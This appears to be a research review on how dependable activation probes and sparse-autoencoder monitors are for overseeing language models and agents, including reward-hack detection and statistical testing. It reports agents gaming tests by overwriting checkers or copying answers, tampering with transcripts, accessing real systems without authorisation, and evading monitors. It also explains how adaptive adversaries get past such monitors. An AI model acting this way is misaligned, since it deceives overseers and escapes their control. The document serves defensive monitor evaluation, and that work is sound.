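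When the model's answer changes, the probe may be right to change its verdict, but this makes alarms hard to reproduce. An investigator who reruns a flagged conversation may get a different answer and no alarm. Khatri suggests using software whose results don't depend on batch size, or feeding the saved answer back through the model in a fixed way before applying the probe. Running the model with 32-bit numbers also works, but takes twice the memory. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

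Safety monitors may be less stable than these results suggest. Sentiment and spam are easy tasks, commercial services often use larger batches, and a threshold set to allow few false alarms may have more requests close to it. Monitors that compare a prompt with its nearest stored neighbours, like the one Zhang and colleagues built against jailbreaks, could be affected more than probes. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 altered about 5% of prompts' ten nearest neighbours, and more than half of the ten nearest neighbours at the twentieth generated token.

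### Sparse features that switch off

A sparse autoencoder can turn a small change in a hidden layer into an abrupt change in the summary. Many sparse autoencoders keep only the *k* highest-scoring features for each input and set the rest to zero, so a feature just inside the cutoff can disappear when another feature's score rises slightly. An operator who reads the features as a list of concepts would see one concept vanish and another appear.

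Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the list of most active features stays the same when one word changes. They tested Llama-3-8B and two sizes of Gemma 2. Between 66% and 73% of the list stayed the same when they replaced a word with an ordinary synonym, but only about 20% to 30% did when they chose the replacement to cause as much disruption as possible.

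The models' activations changed much less. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to detect one property of each text, such as whether a request was harmful or a sentence had positive sentiment. The adversarial replacements raised the probes' false negative rates by at most 4.5 percentage points, and usually by less than 2. So the concept labels can change while the activations still contain the same information about the request. It is less certain that the models' behaviour stays the same, because the researchers checked it only by reading the models' own summaries of the texts and did not measure whether the models still complied or refused.

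Synonyms never switched on or off any of the individual features that Li and colleagues tracked, but these were the most and least active features for each text, which are the hardest to switch by accident. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* that, in GPT-2, rewording a text switched off 94% of the active features nearest the cutoff and 0.6% of those farthest from it.

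Huang and colleagues define a feature's *sensitivity* as the chance that it stays active when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning. When they enlarged the dictionary from 3,072 to 12,288 features and raised *k* from 32 to 128, the sensitivity of common features fell from 0.998 to 0.956. The sensitivity of features active in only 0.5% to 5% of cases fell more, from 0.650 to 0.585. Separate tests showed that the larger *k* caused the drop, although it also made the autoencoder's reconstructions more accurate. A developer who judged autoencoders by their reconstructions would therefore tend to choose a less reliable one.

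Harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic, so the features a safety monitor needs may well be rare too. Huang and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training the autoencoder to keep each feature ranked above its competitors when the wording changes. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of GPT-2's rare features from 0.467 to 0.555. The gain was under two points on a Qwen model, and there was no gain on Gemma 2. A classifier that combines many features, as Tillman and Mossing's does, should depend less on any single feature.

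### Thresholds after a software update

Updating the model can move every score at once. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes on open models, set each probe's threshold for 1% false alarms, and then replaced each model with a later version without changing the probe or threshold. In 18 such tests, covering 16 public updates, the false alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one.

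False alarms rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when Mistral-7B, originally trained only to continue text, was further trained to follow instructions. At another layer of the same model, the probe went from flagging 5% of XSTest's safe prompts, which only sound dangerous, to flagging 48%. A later update of the instruction-following model moved the scores the other way, and the probe caught only 36.5% of harmful prompts, down from 73.8%.

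AUROC revealed neither problem. It changed by less than 0.006 in all 18 tests, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Shire and Kim found that changes in the average and spread of the harmless prompts' scores explained most of the drift. An operator can therefore check for drift by rescoring a fixed set of harmless prompts after each update. Resetting the threshold using such prompts required no new labels and brought the false alarm rate to within a few percent of its target in all nine tests where they tried it.

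Updates can also worsen the ranking. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* froze probes on two open models and counted how often an update lowered the probes' AUROC by at least 0.05. Storing the model's weights with fewer digits did so in 1% to 3% of cases, and further training in 43% to 54%. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a drop of 8.1 points after one round of training Qwen2.5-7B to refuse, and no comparable drop from storing its weights with fewer digits. Shire and Kim's probes may have held up better because they averaged over many tokens and used each model's best layer, whereas *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* read the last token at six layers.

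Probes for private information were the most fragile in that study, with large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes trained on prompts that a model should or should not refuse. Mapping the new activations back onto the old ones needs no labels, and it repaired all 111 damaged probes it was tried on. But a repaired probe can rank inputs well and still have the wrong threshold. When Shire and Kim tried such mappings, one of their two methods left the false alarm rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every test, although AUROC held up.

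### What the movement costs

Suppose a probe's scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for harmless requests and another centred on 3 for harmful ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives false alarms on 1% of harmless requests and misses 25% of harmful ones. An update might add 1 to every score. Alternatively, typos and other variation might add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.75, raising both curves' standard deviations to 1.25.

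| Situation | Threshold | False alarms | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 2.33 | 1% | 25% |
| Every score rises by 1 | 2.33 | 9% | 5% |
| The same, threshold reset | 3.33 | 1% | 25% |
| Noise widens both curves | 2.33 | 3% | 30% |
| The same, threshold reset | 2.91 | 1% | 47% |

Resetting the threshold fully corrects the uniform shift but not the noise, which makes the two curves overlap more. The operator has to accept either three times as many false alarms or nearly twice as many misses, although the AUROC has fallen only from 0.98 to 0.96. Real typos barely move most scores and move a few a long way, but the operator faces the same choice.

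A public service will usually accept more misses to avoid false alarms, as Google's weighting of the two errors implies. The higher threshold also makes evasion easier. A typical harmful request scores 3, so an adversary originally had to lower the score by 0.67 to avoid an alarm. With the threshold at 2.91, the adversary has to lower it by only 0.09.

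## Probes that look for cheating by AI agents

Google and Anthropic built their probes to catch users who ask for dangerous help. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from January 2026, points out that neither system deals with misconduct by the model itself. An AI agent, which carries out tasks by taking actions such as running programs, can misbehave even when the user's request is harmless. One common form is *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well on a task by cheating.

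### How agents cheat

Developers train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, but the automatic checks for success often have loopholes. In *Steering RL Training*, a Qwen model had to solve coding problems but could overwrite the function that tested its answers. It learned to do so within about 80 to 100 training steps in every run, and afterwards cheated 79% of the time. Forkast, a news site, reports that the open model Kimi K3 read a test's answers on the code-sharing site GitHub instead of working them out.

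Goodfire tested Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, three of the most capable open models, on three common benchmarks for agents. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. Typical behaviour included reasoning about hidden tests and copying solutions from memory despite instructions to solve the problem independently. Goodfire also lists recognising that a task is an evaluation, which many people would not call cheating by itself, so the rates depend on how broadly one defines reward hacking.

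Goodfire warns that rewarding a model for cheating on tests may also push it towards other kinds of misconduct. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a range of coding tasks with loopholes. Both models learned to cheat and also cheated on new tasks with a different structure, but neither became egregiously misaligned.

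### The signal that Goodfire found

Goodfire looked for a direction in the models' activations that accompanies cheating. It used the *difference in means*, the simplest way to build a probe from labelled examples:

*w* = *m*(cheating) − *m*(honest), with score *s* = *w*·*x*

Here *m* is the average activation over each group of examples, and *x* is the activation being scored. The examples were short, synthetic pieces of code.

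To learn what this direction represents, Goodfire searched internet text for the passages that activated it most strongly. One described manufacturers who design processors to be fast only during a speed test. Another described a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, but cheated by hiding the information it would need later in a nearly invisible signal. These passages are ordinary prose that looks nothing like the synthetic code, which is good evidence that the direction represents a general idea of gaming a measure.

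The signal is strong even when a model only reads a web passage about a rigged speed test, so a monitor could mistake reading about cheating for cheating. An agent assigned to close a loophole, or to review another agent's work for cheating, might produce the same signal. Goodfire writes that models "know" when they are reward hacking, but the web passages show only that models represent the concept. Tests on agents at work are needed to show whether the signal marks the model's own conduct.

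Goodfire reports that its probes detect the signal "quite effectively" and generalise well beyond their training data. It suggests using them to pause an agent mid-hack, and to find broken or impossible training tasks that encourage cheating so that developers can fix them. Probes can be less accurate when used to find faulty tasks, because a developer can compare alarm rates over hundreds of attempts and doesn't need a reliable result for each one.

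Goodfire sells monitors of this kind, so it has a financial interest in these results. Its *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes earlier probes, which detect personal information handled by the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. They performed about as well as language-model judges at far lower cost, and the ones built on sparse features generalised from synthetic to real data much better than other probes. Personal information is easier to label than cheating, though, since a name or phone number is visible in the text. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Anthropic has backed Goodfire and that OpenAI considered buying it. Both companies are among the likeliest customers for such monitors.

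### Deciding what counts as cheating

People can usually label a user's request by reading it, but whether an agent cheated may depend on facts outside the conversation or on a single line of its instructions. For instance, copying a known solution from memory is cheating only if the agent was supposed to find its own.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems in four incidents during security tests. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The attacks were unauthorised because this connection led to real systems instead of the simulated targets Claude had been assigned to attack. A probe could detect the connection only if Claude's activations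 reflected it.

A model's written reasoning isn't always enough to show whether it is cheating. Yudelson and Ivanov's version of GPT-OSS 120b often wrote "let's cheat", which any reader would notice. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* deals with the harder case, in which the reasoning looks innocent. Its method, TRACE, relies on cheating being easier than solving the task, and measures how early the model could stop reasoning and still earn a high reward. A very early point suggests a shortcut, but easy problems also take little reasoning, so the result has to be compared with honest solutions to problems of similar difficulty.

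Wrong labels can make a good probe look worse than a bad one. Suppose agents cheat in 550 of 1,000 attempts, and a judge who reads the text misses 50 of these because they left no written trace. The judge then labels 500 attempts as cheating and 500 as honest.

| Probe | False positive rate according to the labels | True false positive rate | True false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects all 550 cases | 10% | 0% | 0% |
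| Repeats the judge's mistakes | 0% | 0% | 9% |

Goodfire found that probes catch cases of cheating that monitors of written reasoning miss. But when a probe and a text judge disagree, the text alone can't show which is right. Repeating the test with the loophole closed can help settle this, since an agent that had really solved the task should usually still succeed.

Measuring how well two judges agree is also harder than it looks. *Probing is not enough* presents SIEVE, a tool for auditing probes that first checks its own judges and other instruments, and withholds its strongest claims if one of them fails. It discusses a paradox in *kappa*, a common measure of agreement:

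κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two judges each label 96 of 100 attempts as cheating. They both label 93 attempts as cheating and one as honest, so they agree on 94%. But two judges who labelled attempts at random in those proportions would agree 92.3% of the time, so κ is only 0.22. The low value reflects the lack of evidence that the judges can recognise an honest attempt. When cheating rates are as high as those Goodfire found, a study needs to report more than percentage agreement.

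### Topic, wording or intention

Even with perfect labels, a probe may learn the subject of the cheating examples instead of the cheating. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for how much the text concerns tests and one for cheating, and the average cheating example is at (3, 2). If the honest examples are ordinary code that rarely mentions tests, their average might be (1, 0), and subtracting it gives *w* = (2, 2). If the honest examples mention tests as often as the cheating examples do, their average is (3, 0), and *w* = (0, 2).

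| New case | Activation | Score with unmatched examples | Score with matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agent repairing a set of tests | (4, 0) | 8 | 0 |
| Agent cheating without mentioning tests | (0, 2) | 4 | 4 |

With unmatched examples, the honest agent scores twice as high as the cheat, and no threshold can correct this.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, identify a related fault in probes that detect weapons requests. These probes often rely on a few high-scoring tokens, so sensitive terms raise false alarms in harmless contexts. To fix this, the researchers train the probe to require more than one piece of evidence. That should help when an alarming word appears in passing, but it would help less with an agent that spends an hour repairing tests, because nearly everything the agent reads and writes concerns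 the suspicious topic.

Several comparisons can separate these explanations:

| Comparison | Result that suggests a confound |
|---|---|
| Cheating and honest attempts at the same task | The scores hardly differ |
| Honest attempts with the loophole open and closed | The score is higher with the loophole open |
| The same shortcut, permitted and forbidden | The permitted shortcut scores just as high |
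| Agents that cheat, and agents that report or prevent cheating | Both groups score high |
| The original instructions and a paraphrase | The score moves although the behaviour stays the same |

Goodfire searched web text to test what its direction represents. It also found that the probes generalise, which makes it less likely that they detect only a quirk of the synthetic code. These comparisons are still needed, because an agent can encounter the topic of tests and loopholes on almost any benchmark.

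*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* examines the role of the agent's surroundings more directly, using altered versions of ALFWorld, a simulated household, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The researchers gave the agents small add-on networks trained on examples of reward hacking. The tendency to cheat carried over into the agents' choice of actions, especially where the surroundings offered a way to earn reward without doing the task. For each decision, the study recorded an activation score, the context, and how uncertain the model was about each token. It concludes that developers cannot rely on activations alone to mitigate the cheating.

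Another kind of control edits the activations. Ablation removes the probe's direction from an activation, replacing *x* with *x* − (*w*·*x*)*w*/‖*w*‖². If the agent then cheats less, the direction was necessary for some of the cheating. Steering adds a multiple α*w* instead, and if the agent then cheats more, the direction is sufficient to cause some cheating. *Probing is not enough* treats these as separate conclusions, each with a limited meaning. Both tests need a comparison with edits of similar size along random directions, because any large enough edit can change how an agent behaves.

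A probe can be useful without passing either test, because detecting a reliable symptom of cheating is enough on ordinary data. But steering also helps show how easily the decision could change without the probe detecting it. If the decision depends on a score with gradient *g*, adding α*w* changes that score by about α*g*·*w*. When steering has no effect, *g*·*w* is close to zero, and by the earlier formula the shortest change that alters the decision undetected is barely longer than the shortest change that alters it at all. When steering does have an effect, *g* and *w* overlap, although a large α can produce a visible effect from a small overlap.

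### Whether a simpler check would do

A probe for cheating also has to work better than checking the agent's output. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* tested this in a small experiment, training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on arithmetic problems with a deliberate fault in the program that checked the answers. Linear probes detected the cheating almost perfectly, but so did simple checks of the output, such as searching for particular strings of text. The model learned only obvious tricks, so the experiment couldn't test probes on subtle cheating, where they would be most valuable.

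The usual alternative for larger agents is a language model that reads the transcript, but Goodfire calls this prohibitively expensive at scale and argues that text can mislead. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Some of the models involved tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Goodfire also says newer models seem better able to control what they write in their reasoning.

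A text filter that takes little compute can sometimes leave few enough transcripts for a model to review. Anthropic's investigation of the Claude incidents covered about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed only those. This worked because internet access tends to leave recognisable traces in a transcript. Copying a solution from memory leaves no comparable traces, so a probe is more useful for detecting it.

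The investigation also had a failure that a better filter would not have prevented. An earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth, because it overlooked a set of transcripts that also involved internet access.

### Rare cases and long sessions

The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity, which is one in about 120 million transcripts. Goodfire's benchmarks are at the other extreme, with cheating in at least half of all attempts. Suppose that a probe catches 90% of bad cases and flags 1% of good ones:

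| Share of sessions that are bad | Real alarms per million sessions | False alarms per million sessions | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1 in 120 million | 0.0075 | 10,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |

A probe whose flags are nearly always correct on a benchmark full of cheating will raise almost only false alarms when it is used to find a rare, serious incident. Frequent cheating in a benchmark also makes the probe's false positive rate hard to measure. If an agent cheats in 96% of 1,000 attempts, only 40 are honest. A probe that flags none of those 40 could still have a false positive rate of up to 7%, at 95% confidence.

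Long sessions require an even lower false positive rate. If an agent takes 500 steps and the operator can accept a false alarm in 1% of honest sessions, the probe may wrongly flag only about one step in 50,000, assuming independent errors. Showing with 95% confidence that a probe meets this limit would take about 150,000 independent honest steps with no false alarms. Steps within a session resemble one another, so the test would need more steps than that.

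Scoring each step or token still has an advantage, because it can reveal cheating before the agent finishes. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* describes a method that trains sparse autoencoders and applies linear classifiers to their features to estimate reward hacking at every token.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes activation probes as the first filter in the company's internal monitoring, before a model that reviews activity.

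### Using a probe during training

*Steering RL Training* compared two ways of using a monitor to train cheating out of a model. The *penalty* method lowers the reward of any attempt that the monitor flags, while *screening* leaves flagged attempts out of the training update. The researchers tried both methods with a probe, a language-model judge, a monitor with access to the correct answer, and a deliberately less accurate version of that monitor.

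Either method can teach the model to evade the probe. Suppose a model cheats in 79 of 100 attempts, and screening removes 90% of the cheating attempts and 5% of the honest ones. About eight cheating attempts and 20 honest ones remain, so 28% of the attempts used for training still involve cheating. The probe missed all of these, so if they earn high rewards, training reinforces the kinds of cheating it fails to detect, and the false negative rate measured before training no longer applies.

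Training then pushes the model to evade the monitor, even though no one designed an attack. *AI Safety at the Frontier* identifies this evasion as a problem that the Google and Anthropic systems do not address. Goodfire proposes using alarms to find and repair faulty tasks. This creates less pressure to evade the probe, because the model earns no reward for a low probe score.

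## Tests that would justify relying on a summary

A monitor's measured error rate can stop being accurate when further training changes the model, as when agents learn to evade a probe. New users, new tasks and determined adversaries can also make it inaccurate. Different tests rule out different failures, and how many a monitor should pass depends on how much harm its errors could cause.

### Counting misses

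Suppose a monitor raises an alarm on all 3,000 bad cases in a test. If its true miss rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once *p* reaches about 0.1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most about 0.1%. For *n* bad cases without a miss, the 95% limit is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. A single miss in the 3,000 would raise the limit to 0.16%.

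The trials have to be independent. If the 3,000 cases are rewordings of 30 basic attacks, and the monitor tends to catch or miss all the rewordings of an attack together, the cases count as only about 30 trials. The limit is then nearly 10%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists three conditions for using a test to predict how a system will behave in use. The sample must be large enough, which is the only condition that running more trials helps to meet. The test inputs must also resemble those the system will receive in use, and passing must reflect a general property of the system rather than familiarity with the test.

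The second condition can matter far more than sample size. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, tested a language model that reviews the actions of AI agents. The same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them. In a test of 3,000 successful attacks, it would miss about 6 at the lower rate and 690 at the higher.

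A clean result is also weak evidence about rare failures. Kaur asks how much a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark, should lower the odds that the failure rate is a given value rather than half that value. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the odds of the higher one fall by a factor of about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.3. If the higher rate is below about 14 in a million, even 100,000 clean trials would not halve the odds.

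Many published tests are much smaller than this. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports that a monitor for a driving system caught 29 of 31 failures, so the true miss rate could be from about 1% to 21%. The monitor also raised no false alarms in 100 normal runs. The paper calls this strong evidence of reliability, but by its calculation the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%.

### Checking real traffic

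Developers can avoid unrealistic test cases by looking in real use for cases the monitor missed. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits its current internal traffic.

Suppose that a monitor leaves a million sessions unflagged, and reviewers examine a random 5% of them and find nothing wrong. If *k* of the million were bad, the chance that the sample contained none of them would be about 0.95ᵏ. That chance is still above 5% when *k* is 58, so the monitor could have missed nearly 60 bad sessions. If the reviewers recognise only half of the bad sessions they see, it could have missed nearly 120.

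Such an audit puts an upper limit on the number of missed cases but may provide almost no information about the miss rate. If one session in 100,000 is bad, a million sessions contain about ten bad ones. A monitor that missed all ten would still pass this audit about 60% of the time.

If 10 in every million sessions are bad, a monitor that catches 90% of bad sessions and flags 0.1% of good ones would raise nine real alarms and about 1,000 false ones per million sessions, so under 1% of its alarms would be real.

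A monitor that raises about 1,000 alarms per million sessions, nine of them correct, may be good enough for choosing which sessions to review. At five minutes per alarm, reviewers would need about 84 hours to find the nine bad sessions, compared with 83,000 hours to review every session. But an operator who closed an account after each alarm would punish about 110 innocent users for every guilty one. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to nine in a million, and demonstrating this would take about 330,000 independent harmless sessions without a false alarm.

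### Pairs of inputs with different decisions

Error rates measure how well a monitor separates good cases from bad ones overall. A paired test measures what happens to the summary when a small change turns one into the other. The tester takes an input *x*, finds a permitted change that reverses the model's decision, and calculates

movement = |*z*(*x*′) − *z*(*x*)| / σ,

where *x*′ is the changed input, *z* is the summary and σ is the summary's standard deviation over ordinary inputs. The tester also records whether *x*′ raises an alarm.

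The changes have to come from a deliberate search, because random noise rarely produces the ones that matter. The search should also try to keep the summary from changing, because Yun and colleagues found that attacks aimed only at the model are much easier to detect.

The summary's average movement can be misleading. Suppose a tester finds 200 pairs, and the summary moves by 3 standard deviations in 180 of them and by 0.05 in the other 20. The average is 2.7, but an adversary needs only one of the 20. The results should include the smallest movements, the share of pairs that raised no alarm, and the size of the changes to the input.

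Testers also need pairs of inputs that differ just as much but lead to the same decision. If the summary changes just as much between these inputs, it is responding to the change in the input rather than to the decision, as some probes did when users made typing errors.

A single input change that reverses the model's decision without raising an alarm proves that the monitor can miss such changes. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the monitor catches them all, because a better search might have succeeded. Testers can check how good their search is by running it on a monitor with a known flaw. If the search misses that flaw, its failure to find others means little. Ruling out missed changes requires a proof that every permitted input change either preserves the decision or raises an alarm.

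### Pushing the activations

Text that reverses a decision is difficult to find, so a search may fail even if the model is vulnerable. Testers with access to the model's internals can instead alter its activations directly and measure how easily its behaviour changes.

*When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) describes three small open models altered to show what such a test can reveal. Each model refuses harmful requests in ordinary use but complies when someone adds a small, fixed vector to the activations of one middle layer.

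Ordinary tests did not distinguish the altered models from the originals. The altered models refused direct harmful requests at least as often as the originals. A probe trained on an original model's activations separated refusals from compliance almost perfectly in both the original and the altered version. Its classifications were correct, but its scores did not show how easily the altered model's refusals could be turned into compliance.

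Jiang and colleagues measure this with a *Latent Vulnerability Score*, the loss of safety per unit of push. For a push δ, it is

[*S*(*y*) − *S*(*y*′)]₊ / (log(1 + ‖δ‖) + 0.0001).

Here *y* is the model's answer without the push, *y*′ is its answer with the push, and *S* is a separate model's rating of how harmless an answer is. The plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero. A push of length 10 that lowers the rating by 2 points gets a score of 0.83, and a push of length 100 that lowers it by the same amount gets 0.43. The logarithm makes the score much less sensitive to the length of the push than a simple ratio would be.

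The table compares each original model with its altered version, listing the original first. The targeted push was optimised for each prompt, while the fixed push used one direction for all prompts and was 6% as long as a typical activation.

| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after a targeted push | 3% → 54% | 9% → 86% | 48% → 82% |
| Harmful answers after a fixed push | 0% → 96% | 8% → 83% | 17% → 88% |
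| Median vulnerability score | 0.22 → 0.56 | 0.23 → 0.71 | 0.08 → 0.22 |
| Steps of harmful training before the model complied with 80% of requests | 10 → 5 | 17 → 5 | 25 → 5 |

Random pushes of the same size as the targeted ones produced harmful answers on at most 12% of prompts, so the weakness was specific to certain directions.

An attack that changes the activations directly may have no equivalent prompt, as Mishra and colleagues showed for steering. But the altered Llama model was also more vulnerable to an attack through text. A jailbreak that changed only the wording succeeded on 52% of 25 harmful requests, compared with 16% for the original model.

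These models show only that such a fault is possible. Jiang and colleagues also tested five larger models released by other developers, four of them with safety training. Of those four, only Qwen2.5-7B responded significantly more to a push in the harmful direction than to a random one, giving harmful answers to 16 of 60 prompts instead of 8. The vulnerability score also has to be read alongside the model's ordinary behaviour, because a model that already gives harmful answers has no safety to lose and scores near zero.

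The experiment measured how fragile the models' decisions were, but not whether a monitor would detect the push. To test detection, a tester could record the summary during each push and look for the shortest push that reverses the decision without raising an alarm. The tester could then compare the result with the prediction from the formula for the shortest hidden change. A large discrepancy would mean the model is too far from linear for the formula to be useful.

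### A bound on everything the summary leaves out

Testers can try only some of the possible perturbations. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using ideas from statistical physics to prove a limit that holds for all of them.

Physicists often simplify a system by *coarse-graining*: averaging over its fine details and keeping only the variables that govern its large-scale behaviour. For example, they can predict the pressure of a fixed amount of gas from its temperature and volume, without knowing the position of every molecule. *Renormalisation* is a framework for working out which details matter as the scale of description changes.

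In a neural network, the variables kept would form the summary. Greenspan and colleagues want to prove that changes confined to the discarded details cannot shift a chosen behaviour *X* by more than a tolerance ε:

|*X*(*h* + δ) − *X*(*h*)| ≤ ε

for every such change δ to the activations *h*. They call this property *separation of scales*. If *X* is the score behind a decision, and the score is further than ε from the point where the decision reverses, no change in the discarded details can reverse it.

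The three-activation example shows how hard this can be. Its summary keeps *h*₁, but a change of 0.26 in the discarded *h*₃ moves the score by 5.2. The tolerance would have to be at least that large, so the guarantee would not protect an input with a score of 5. Greenspan and colleagues anticipate this kind of failure. They call a feature *dangerously irrelevant* if it shrinks under coarse-graining but still affects large-scale behaviour.

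They also describe a weaker, probabilistic version of the guarantee, which they consider reasonably achievable. It would help against accidental failures, but a limit that holds only with high probability on ordinary inputs gives little protection from an adversary, who can choose unusual inputs.

So far this is a research agenda, and no one has proven a bound for any model in use. It still needs a toy model for studying how features combine at different scales and a general tool for extracting such features from real networks. Greenspan and colleagues expect rigorous guarantees to hold first in toy models and under restricted conditions, and acknowledge that the guarantees may weaken in realistic settings. Until such guarantees exist, researchers can check the property only by experiment, pushing the activations along the directions the summary discards and measuring whether the behaviour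 stays within the tolerance.

### Testers who know the monitor

Resisting fixed attacks is little evidence that a monitor will resist an adversary who knows how it works, and even a test with attacks adapted to the monitor may be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all thirteen defences they studied, although almost all of the designers had already run adaptive tests.

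A claim that a monitor "withstood adaptive attacks" is hard to interpret without knowing who attacked it and what they had to work with. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) gives both. Two testers, one from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system. They had access to OpenAI's code, internal documents, and the prompts and settings of its monitors, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They found several new vulnerabilities. They state that their findings apply to the system as it stood on 21 July, and not to changes that OpenAI was making at the time.

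To judge a test of an activation monitor, readers need to know whether the testers had the model's weights, the probe and its threshold, and whether they could see the probe's score after each attempt. Readers also need to know how many attempts the testers made and how much computing power they used. Inputs that avoid an alarm but that the model refuses should not count as successful attacks.

A failed attack is stronger evidence that a monitor is strong if the testers would defeat weak monitors much more often than strong ones. By Kaur's method, if a team would defeat 90% of weak monitors but only 10% of strong ones, a failed attack by that team cuts the odds that the monitor is weak by a factor of nine. A fixed test might need about 4,400 prompts to give as much evidence about a failure rate of 0.1%. But if the team would defeat 90% of weak monitors and 85% of strong ones, a failed attack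 cuts the odds by only a third. A developer can get some idea of these rates by having the team also attack a deliberately weakened monitor.

Even the best adaptive test covers only adversaries with about as much skill, time and knowledge as the testers. Someone may also discover a new attack method soon after the test.

### After the test

An adversary may also wait until the test is over. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, studies an adversary that leaves a system alone until it has passed its safety test and then starts to interfere. If approval is permanent and nobody checks later behaviour, no test can prevent this, because the system behaves exactly like a safe one while anyone is looking. Over *H* later trials, such an adversary can cause an expected number of extra bad events of at least

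*H*(*v* − *p*)(1 − γ),

where *v* is the rate of bad events under interference, *p* is the normal rate and 1 − γ is the minimum chance that an untouched system passes. With 1,000 trials, rates of 50% and 1%, and a 95% chance of passing, that is about 465 extra bad events. A stricter test does not reduce this number unless it also makes untouched systems less likely to pass.

Continued monitoring reduces the number of extra bad events, provided that the operator can withdraw approval. Under Singh's proposed rule, that number grows roughly with the square root of the number of trials instead of in proportion to it. In one experiment, the rule cut violations from 12 to 3.8 per 24 assigned tasks, even though the adversary could see the rule and the running score. It also reduced the number of tasks the system carried out. The rule uses recorded outcomes, not activations, so it depends on someone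 noticing the bad events. An operator applying it to an activation monitor would therefore need to keep auditing unflagged traffic after launch.

An update to the model is another reason to test again. Shire and Kim found that rescoring a fixed set of harmless prompts can reveal a shifted threshold, but the set has to be large. If the false positive rate doubles from 1% to 2%, a set of 300 prompts produces six alarms instead of three, which could easily be chance. A set of 10,000 produces 200 instead of 100. Harmless prompts cannot show whether the monitor now misses changes it used to catch, so the developer also has to repeat the paired and adaptive tests.

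New models may also be harder to monitor than the ones they replace. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) uses AISI's pre-release tests of models to track the properties that monitors depend on. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. An earlier AISI report, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), lists activations as one of five sources of evidence for overseeing AI, and recommends that developers track and report changes in the properties that make each source useful.

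### Evidence for each use

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says monitors should detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved, so that automatic safeguards or people can step in. A probe trained on one label, such as "cyber misuse", would cover only a small part of that list. The primer also warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. An agent with more access or a higher-stakes task could do more harm, so relying on its monitor should require stronger evidence.

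*Sorting cases for review* requires the least evidence, because a reviewer can correct false alarms. The developer should report what share of bad cases the summary catches when it raises only as many alarms as reviewers can handle, and how much it adds to monitoring the model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI's internal system sorts cases with probes and a reviewing model, then passes them to an investigating agent, an automated investigation and, if necessary, people. As in Google's cascade, later layers cannot correct the probes' misses if they receive only flagged cases. Sending them a random share of unflagged cases as well would limit how long a serious fault could go unnoticed.

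*Blocking an action* requires a tested limit on false alarms at the exact threshold in use, because no one reviews a mistaken block before it affects someone. The alarm also has to come before the harm. If people have a reason to get around the block, the monitor should also have passed paired and adaptive tests on the current version of the model.

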